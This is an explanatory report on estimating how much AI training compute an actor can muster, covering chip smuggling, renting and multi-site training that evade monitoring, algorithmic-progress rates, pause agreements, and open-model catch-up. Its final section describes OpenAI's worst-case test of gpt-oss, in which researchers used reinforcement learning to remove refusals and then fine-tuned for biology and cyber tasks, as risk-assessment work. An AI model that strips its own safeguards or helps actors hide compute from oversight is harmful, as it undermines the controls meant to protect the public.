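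The errors can be larger when analysts misread the equipment. Epoch AI first calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses a few pictures to estimate the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Coloured blurs on some of the fans indicate that they were turning, which is part of the evidence that the buildings were operating. By August 2026 three buildings were in use, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The same power would run about 117,000 H100s, so an analyst who assumed that the site held Nvidia chips would have overestimated its capacity by more than 40%.

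### Company statements and cloud records

Permits and company statements help correct such mistakes. Local authorities often publish air-quality permits that list a site's backup generators, although plans change and some sites have far less backup power than they need at peak. Epoch AI compared six sources for the total power of each building at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

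Estimates of a company's computing power are uncertain even when the company discloses its power use. OpenAI says it used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers.

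The best evidence of how much computing power an actor can use would be cloud companies' records of who rented which chips and for how long, but outsiders rarely see them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a "know your customer" scheme, which would require cloud companies to check who their clients are.

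### The largest clusters in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site had about 824 MW. New Carlisle therefore has at least 250 times the power the hypothetical group needs.

Such rankings go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. An assessor who checks once a year could therefore miss a whole new site.

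The database is also incomplete. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it held 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. It generally includes a site only if the planned power is at least about 100 MW, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. The invented group would use far less power than that, so an assessor would have to learn of it from sellers, landlords, cloud companies or the group's own staff.

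### What a chip count leaves out

An actor's total chips set an upper limit on the compute it can use for a single training run, but developers rarely come close to that limit because they also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. In 2025, serving customers took about half of OpenAI's total compute.

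An assessor who forecasts a training run from a company's chip count and past runs can predict a much larger run than the company carries out. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Training GPT-5 at the scale suggested by earlier models would have occupied about half of them for three months, which Josh You called "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than its predecessor and relied more on post-training.

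In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. That capacity could be used to train one very large model or dozens of small ones.

The invented group has never trained a model, and its first attempts may well fail. If it spent half its 90 days on experiments and failed runs, its final run would fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Data could also limit the group, because somebody has to collect and clean the training text. By the formula C = 6ND, a model with 70 billion parameters would need almost 15 trillion tokens to use up 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times as many as the Commission's example language model.

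Skilled engineers keep more of their chips busy, which shows up in utilisation, but they also get more out of each operation. Transformer reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said, "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." Chip counts mostly reflect a developer's money rather than its skill with algorithms.

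### Smuggled, rented and scattered chips

Some actors also have access to chips that ownership records miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI compute. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000, and most of the uncertainty is about undetected smuggling. The model allows for a detection rate from 10% to 80%.

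A separate calculation based on the number of sellers inside China gave a median of 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the chips alleged to have gone missing elsewhere. The agreement between these estimates is somewhat reassuring, although they share a few cases. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Customs records are also consistent with smuggling, though they do not prove it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

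Renting is legal in most cases and probably matters more for a small group. Renting 2,000 chips for 90 days would cost between $6.5 million and $13 million, at the $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour that Epoch AI used to estimate the cost of an OpenAI training run. Buying them would cost about $62 million. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company, so a search by owner would not find the group.

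Training can also run across several sites. Each site then looks too small to matter, and an assessor who examines only the largest will underestimate the total. Chips at different sites take longer to exchange data, which lowers their utilisation, but Barnett points out that both frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish methods that reduce this loss.

An estimate of the computing power an actor can put into a training run will be too low if it misses hidden or rented chips, and too high if it includes chips the actor needs for experiments or for serving customers. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. To estimate the worst case, an assessor should count the chips the actor could rent with its budget and assume that it uses nearly all of them for one training run.

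### Whether governments could still restrain training

The plan for restraint in Barnett's August 2026 paper would ban training above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes dangerous models cheaper to train. People could still use existing models. The plan depends on knowing where the chips are.

Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" models very broadly. The definition covers any model that can directly cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to develop another model that can, as well as any model that someone could modify to do either. A harmless model could therefore qualify because of capabilities that fine-tuning might add. An AI research assistant could also qualify, even if its work has nothing to do with weapons, because it could substantially help to develop a dangerous model.

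The definition is broad because a ban that covered only the final, harmful model would come too late if an earlier model had already built it. But this breadth makes the definition hard to apply. Nobody can list every possible modification, and the word "substantially" leaves open how much help with research is too much. Barnett assumes that existing models do not qualify. That was harder to take for granted by November, when Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold for AI research.

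He describes fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches to AI, including gains from running models for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can operate autonomously |
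| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across many sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The five pathways in the top row involve knowledge or software, which people can copy without limit. The hardware pathways presumably rank lower because governments could in principle still find and collect chips. The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and his institute favours restraint. He is also more pessimistic about hardware in his text than in his table, warning that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible".

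Finke, who studies how countries might end an agreement to limit AI, thinks such an agreement could be crucial. He is not replying to Barnett, but he raises three difficulties for any plan of this kind. A cap on training compute would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models below the cap. Broad restrictions would also prevent some of the benefits of AI. And a state that loses too much control over its own affairs is more likely to break the agreement.

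Barnett accepts the point about algorithms, so he wants to restrict research as well as training. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would make the plan more complete but also more intrusive, which adds to Finke's worry that states would break it. One reply is that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. However, those inspectors were looking for missiles, which are considerably easier to find than ideas about algorithms.

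For now, Barnett proposes milder steps, such as chips that report their location, limits on direct sales to small buyers and mandatory reporting of hardware stockpiles. Governments could adopt these without halting AI, and they would improve the chip count, the weakest input in the formula. However, limiting direct sales would steer small buyers towards cloud services, making universities and start-ups even more dependent on the few companies that already own most of the world's AI chips.

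How feasible monitoring is depends mostly on where governments set the compute limit. They can probably watch gigawatt data centres, which are visible from space and belong to a few companies. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would also require them to find clusters like the hypothetical group's, which could reach that limit in only about 15 days using a few megawatts. A much higher limit would be easier to enforce, but it would protect people only if dangerous models need that much compute.

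## Correcting for better algorithms

A compute limit protects less as time passes, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A group with too few chips today may have enough in two years without buying any more. An assessor therefore has to estimate how fast the compute requirement falls and judge whether the group can use the methods that lower it.

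### Effective compute

Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress. They express its effect as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. Suppose developers in 2028 need a third of the compute they needed in 2026 to reach the same capability. A training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 then has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 2026 standards. Part of the gain comes from better training data, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead.

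The simplest way to measure the gain is to pick a level of performance and compare how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt 15 popular models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the level chosen. Old methods can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so algorithms appear to have contributed little. They might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard level, in which case algorithms appear to explain nearly all of the progress.

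### A loss equation that includes the date

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a single level by fitting an equation to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known relationship between a model's size, its training data and its loss, the average error in predicting text:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

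Here L is the loss, and N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the evaluations.

This equation has no place for better methods, so Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with an "effective model size" and "effective data":

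effective N = N × exp(g₁(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × exp(g₂(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a reference year, and g₁ and g₂ are the rates at which methods improve. A newer model with the same N and D gets a lower predicted loss, as though it were larger and had been trained on more text. Because training compute is about 6ND, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if effective model size and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

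Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. This is equivalent to compute efficiency improving 2.8× a year, which most writers round to 3×, with an interval of about 1.5× to 64×.

The estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues warned that their data showed no gain as large as 10,000×, and that they had no strong evidence that an extremely small new model could now match a very large old one. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine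 times slower.

### Estimates based on benchmarks

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do after post-training, so later researchers turned to benchmarks. The best models score near the maximum on most benchmarks within a year or two, which makes it difficult to compare models over longer periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and a model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be compared through the benchmarks each shares with other models.

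The next step separates the contribution of compute from that of better methods:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The constant k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers needed models of different sizes that one developer had trained the same way. They had enough data for only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

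The first two generations of Llama give estimates of 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Compute seems to have added less capability in the Llama 3.1 family, so better methods account for more of the overall improvement in the calculation. The researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1× to 50× a year, and they estimated k from only twelve models.

Scher (2025), who was also the first author of the treaty proposal with the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, took a more direct approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of 13 levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher measured how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16× a year. An average weighted by Scher's own judgement of which levels had the best data was close to 60×.

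This method makes fewer assumptions but is very sensitive to individual models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would show a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. Scher's results for individual levels range from 2× to 30,000× a year. One commenter argued that the result was largely due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models that had used a great deal of compute inefficiently. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew that claim but still considered the method unreliable.

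Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Scher and the commenter disagreed less than their argument suggested. Scher forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall 20× in the year after its release, and the commenter forecast a fall of about 13×.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Predicting how fast the best models will improve requires estimating how much more a leader could achieve with the same compute. An assessor worried about a small group needs to know how quickly the compute needed to repeat a leader's results is falling. Scher measured this second rate, which is likely to be faster because a follower knows that the capability is possible, may have read how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs.

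Such distillation can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher model with 3% of the training compute. The *Rosetta Stone* study excludes distilled models where it can identify them, because their training compute does not include the compute used to train the teacher. Scher includes them because real latecomers will use whatever models exist. Including them is better for assessing a latecomer, provided that the latecomer can get enough of the teacher's outputs. A leader gains less from distillation because it has no stronger model to learn from.

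Better data probably explain much of the rest. Epoch AI observes that a gain of 10× a year would have raised efficiency a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models do not differ that much in design. Developers have moved from largely unfiltered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text that targets the tasks they care about. This is a real gain if the tasks are useful, but it can also inflate benchmark scores without improving much else. Newer models are also more likely to have seen test questions during training. Many reason for longer before they answer, which raises their scores but uses extra computing that no measure of training compute includes.

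Several estimates do agree on a figure near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the eight-month halving time alongside a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and about 3× from a study of prices. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the price study measured the cost of running models of a given ability, which need not fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train them. The Epoch AI post gives an estimate of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and its author admits that this estimate might change from day to day.

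### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these methods assume that an improvement is worth the same to everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the changes each saved less than half the compute on their own. Multiplying the individual gains gave a predicted total of 21.7×, but a model with all the changes gained only 7.9×. An assessor who multiplies the savings claimed in several published papers will therefore probably overestimate the combined gain a group can achieve.

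The researchers then looked for gains that grow with the amount of compute. They compared Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, the type that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gain from a second change also grew with compute. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used, which wasted little compute in small models but more in large ones. A 2022 study showed that model size and data should grow together.

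Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and could account for a gain of 3,360× since 2012. The two changes that depend on scale made up 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20×, less than the 32× that ten years of Moore's law would bring. On this view, much of the steady progress that Ho and colleagues measured came from developers using more compute on a few good ideas.

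The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and the result is sensitive to how well the LSTMs would have performed at untested sizes. The study also did not test improvements in data or post-training. Still, its results could change the argument about compute caps. Finke objected that algorithms would continue to improve below a cap. If the benefits of the most important improvements only appear in very large training runs, a cap would slow their discovery as well as their use.

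Projecting a past rate into the future is also difficult because the measured rate depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models gains about 63% in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant advantage of about 2× when compared with an ordinary Transformer. An actor that already uses Transformers has no further gain to make from adopting them. However, the switch from LSTMs cannot explain Scher's results, which cover models released years later. Data, distillation and longer "thinking" are more likely causes, and a small group can use all three.

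### How long the invented group would need

Suppose that a leading developer has just trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 81 times the 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the group with 2,000 H100s can use in 90 days. If the group keeps the same chips, better methods have to make up the whole difference:

catch-up time in years = log(81) / log(yearly efficiency gain)

At 3× a year this takes exactly four years, because 3⁴ = 81. The table gives the answer for each estimate. It also gives the answers for 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the results of the hardware calculation with every input at its low end and at its high end.

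| Yearly efficiency gain | Years, if the group has 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Years, at 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Years, at 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 6× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 16× (Scher, median) | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 60× (Scher, weighted average) | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The faster methods improve, the less an error in the chip count matters. If outsiders underestimated the group's compute by a factor of ten, their forecast would be about two years too late if methods improved 3× a year, but only seven months too late at 60× a year. More chips and better methods can substitute for each other. A group that doubled its cluster every year while methods improved 3× a year would catch up in 2.5 years, the same time it would take with a fixed cluster and methods improving 6× a year.

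The calculation's most important assumption is that the new methods reach the group. If leading developers keep their methods secret and prevent others from distilling their models, the group has to rely on published research and its own discoveries, so the rates in the table are too high for it. If failed runs used up half the group's compute, catching up would take about eight months longer at 3× a year and two months longer at 60×.

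The methods must also work at the group's scale. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues are less reassuring on this point than they first appear, because the group's 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is almost 500 times their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. Although the group is small compared with today's leaders, it could use every improvement that worked on such a model, and would miss only those that need much larger runs.

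Finally, the calculation assumes that models with equal benchmark scores are equally dangerous. A model that matches the leader's average on ten benchmarks might be worse at the laboratory troubleshooting that matters for a biological threshold, or better if the group chose its training data for that purpose. The calculation also covers only training from scratch. If someone published the weights of a sufficiently capable model, the group could download them and would not have to wait.

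For a worst-case estimate, the rates of 16× and above seem more suitable than the familiar 3×. They come from recent models, at least partly include post-training, and measure imitation, which is what the group would be doing, but they are also the least certain. An assessor could reasonably plan for a year or two while recognising that it might take four or more.

### Why the leaders gain as well

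An efficiency improvement that helps the group catch up with an old model also helps the leading developer train a new one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects, adapting an analysis of data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more actors can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending buys a better model.

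In the running example, algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, and the group matches the reference model after four years. If the leader then repeated its run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the new methods, its effective compute would be about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the original standard. The leader would still be ahead by a factor of 81, even though the group had matched its old model.

Pilz and colleagues combine better algorithms with cheaper hardware, because an actor is usually limited by money rather than by a fixed set of chips. They cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If the group could increase its cluster's computing power at that rate without spending more, its catch-up time with algorithms improving 3× a year would fall from 4.0 to about 3.0 years.

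They conclude that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first among the developers that spend most on compute and spread to others later. Society can use this catch-up time to prepare. Governments can watch a few large developers, learn from their tests which capabilities are coming, and use the leaders' stronger models to find and repair weaknesses before others can exploit them. This could work fairly well in cybersecurity, where defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it. It would help much less in biology if attacking remains easier than defending, because a group that can make a weapon is dangerous however far ahead the leader is.

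The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling, as it did with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. It can disappear for a particular model if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. The advantage grows when leaders increase their spending faster than everyone else or keep their best methods secret. It would also grow if algorithmic improvements helped more at larger scale, since the largest developers would benefit most from the same idea.

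### Catch-up time during a pause

A country that considers pausing its AI development needs to know how soon a rival would catch up. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November, models this with a leader and a follower. The follower's progress has two sources:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The gap is the difference in capability between the two countries, and δ is the share of it that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. The second term puts a number on the assumption that methods reach the follower. It also means that the follower slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped, because less remains to copy. If the speed of the follower's own research, a, stayed constant, catching up would take:

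catch-up time = ln(1 + δ × gap / a) / δ

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader, and 81% of its progress at the start comes from learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause research on more capable models, so their capabilities stay fixed, but that both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. If the follower secretly continues its research from the start of the pause, it reaches the leader's level in 12 months. If it complies for one year before resuming, it needs 8.61 months from that point, and if it complies for two years, it needs 5.74 months.

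The visible gap between the two countries is the same on all three dates. If the follower broke the agreement on the first day, a leader that took ten months to discover the breach and restart would still be ahead. If the follower broke it a year later, ten months would be too long. Inspectors would therefore have to detect breaches faster as the pause continued, which costs more. With Gan's chosen values, both countries would find the agreement worth its cost for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

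The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which chose them by judgement. Gan set the follower's parameters to reproduce them, so the 12 months are an assumption, and the 81% follows from it. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and learned nothing from the leader, but was still six months behind, its catch-up time would be 4.4 months at the start of the pause and 1.2 months after two years. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates of any country's abilities.

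Being overtaken at the frozen level might also matter less than it does in the model. In the main example, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower advanced would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because it would do research much faster after restarting. In the game, a temporary lead is valuable in itself. That would be true if the follower could use the lead for a decisive cyberattack, for instance, but not in every case.

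Catch-up time falls during the pause in all of Gan's variations, so this finding is more secure than the dates. It falls because the follower's compute continues to grow. An agreement that also froze the supply of chips would stop this fall, which supports the proposals to track hardware. The model has no separate term for better training methods that other researchers might publish during the pause. If such research continued, catch-up time would presumably fall faster than Gan calculates.

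## Estimating what fine-tuning could add to an existing model

The group with 2,000 chips could avoid one to four years of catching up if it downloaded an open-weight model or stole a closed one. It would then need its chips only to improve that model. To account for this route, an assessor has to estimate how good the available models are and how much the group could improve them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

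Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the open model with the highest score and found the most recent date when no available model scored significantly higher.

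This test is generous because the analysts counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of many recalculations, each using a random resample of the benchmark results. If they had required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag would have been six months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

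The lag is based on release dates and general benchmark scores, so it does not measure how soon open models can help with weapons. Epoch AI also thinks it may understate the true gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies do not always release their best models. The lag also varies by task. Open models were about seven months behind in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

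The difference in ability can also be large despite a short lag if the leaders are improving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a comparison from June, uses a different index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51. This was the same score as GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

One model in Epoch AI's data is close to what the group's cluster could produce. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 with open weights in January 2026, after training it with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the group's 6.2 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the ECI, about the same as Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and for which Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By these estimates, Moonshot matched a model that had used about 86 times as much compute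 in less than seven months, which is faster than any rate in the catch-up table. The comparison exaggerates Moonshot's progress, because Grok 4 used far more compute than other models of similar ability. Moonshot also had experience that the group lacks, but the group can download Kimi K2.5 instead of repeating Moonshot's work.

The group's catch-up time depends on its own chips and skill, whereas the four-month lag depends on what the best open developers can train and choose to publish. If those developers stopped publishing, the group would keep the models it had already downloaded but would have to make any further progress itself.

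With stolen weights, there is no lag. The group's 90 days of computing come to about 1.2% of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that the leading developer in the running example used. That is far too little to train such a model but may be enough to improve a stolen copy.

### Measuring post-training gains in compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed ways to improve a model after its initial training. Besides fine-tuning on better data, developers can give the model tools, change its prompts, add scaffolding, or have it produce several answers and pick the best. Researchers had reported these gains on different benchmarks, where five points on one might mean much more than five points on another. To compare them, the survey converts each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement:

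compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute that went into the model, and C′ is the compute a developer would need to train an equally good model without the enhancement.

For example, Google trained two versions of its PaLM model, with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. Prompting the smaller model to work through school mathematics problems step by step raised its score by more than switching to the larger model would have. The compute-equivalent gain was about 9. The technique needed no extra training, but producing each answer took up to ten times as much compute.

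This example probably overstates the gain, because Google trained the larger PaLM on too little text for its size, which wasted some of the extra compute. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with more recent models, they found smaller gains.

Most enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, 1% is about 5 × 10²² FLOP, which the group's cluster could supply in 17 hours. A compute limit that permits ordinary research would not prevent fine-tuning on that scale.

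However, the gains are often narrow. Researchers taught one small model to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and other tools. It then answered questions of fact and arithmetic better than a model trained with 20 times as much compute, but it did not get noticeably better at translation.

The gains from several enhancements probably do not multiply when the enhancements are combined, as with the training methods that Gundlach and colleagues tested, though Davidson and colleagues found few studies of this. A very high gain can also mean that extra training compute does little for a particular benchmark. In one case, Davidson and colleagues extrapolated a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, a figure that reflects the method more than the model. The measure can fail for agents that run code or browse the web, because no amount of pretraining lets a bare language model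 do those things.

### What reasoning models added

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first "reasoning model", which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Its researchers fitted a curve to the scores of earlier GPT models and read off the compute that corresponded to o1's score.

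Across several models and benchmarks, the gain ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. Reasoning training probably increased training compute by less than 20%. Data for Anthropic's Claude models suggest that about half the gain came from this training and half from letting the model think for longer. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement, but benchmarks tend to use tasks with answers that are easy to check, which is where reasoning models do best. The estimates are also uncertain because outsiders do not know for sure which older model each reasoning model was built from.

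An evaluator who tested a model in early 2024 with the best methods of the time would have missed this improvement. DeepSeek's open models show how large it could be. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scores 133 on the ECI. The May 2025 version of R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, scores 142. This 9-point rise is slightly larger than the average gap of 8 points that Epoch AI found between open and closed models in 2026. Estimated training compute rose only from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the group's cluster could supply the difference in about ten days. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek had already trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model.

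A group without DeepSeek's expertise might get less from the same compute if it copied DeepSeek's approach. There is also less left to gain today, because developers now usually include reasoning training before they publish a model, and an attacker who repeated that training would not get the same gain again. The figures of 5×, 10× or 20× therefore describe what post-training can add to a model that has had little of it. To find out how much more it can add to a finished model, somebody has to take one and try to make it more dangerous.

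### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers estimated what fine-tuning could add to the model's capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) examines how capable an attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would add to what people could already do with other open models. The paper leaves out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework, because the model was not close to the High threshold there and fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

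The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a great deal of further training on it. The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training software.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist material and improved its use of a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles, with access to a computer terminal.

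They compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already judged it to be below the company's High threshold, so a model that did no better would presumably be below that threshold too.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average across these tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

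Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, no model completed any of the simulated network attacks. Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding the browser, and neither helped here. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. The model failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in such general skills, so a little more training on hacking could add little.

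OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then published the weights of the original model.

### How far the result can be trusted

"Worst case" is too strong a description of the test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolding simple. They also did not try to put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had removed from the pretraining data, and an attacker might. A better-prepared attacker could therefore get more dangerous capability out of the model than they did.

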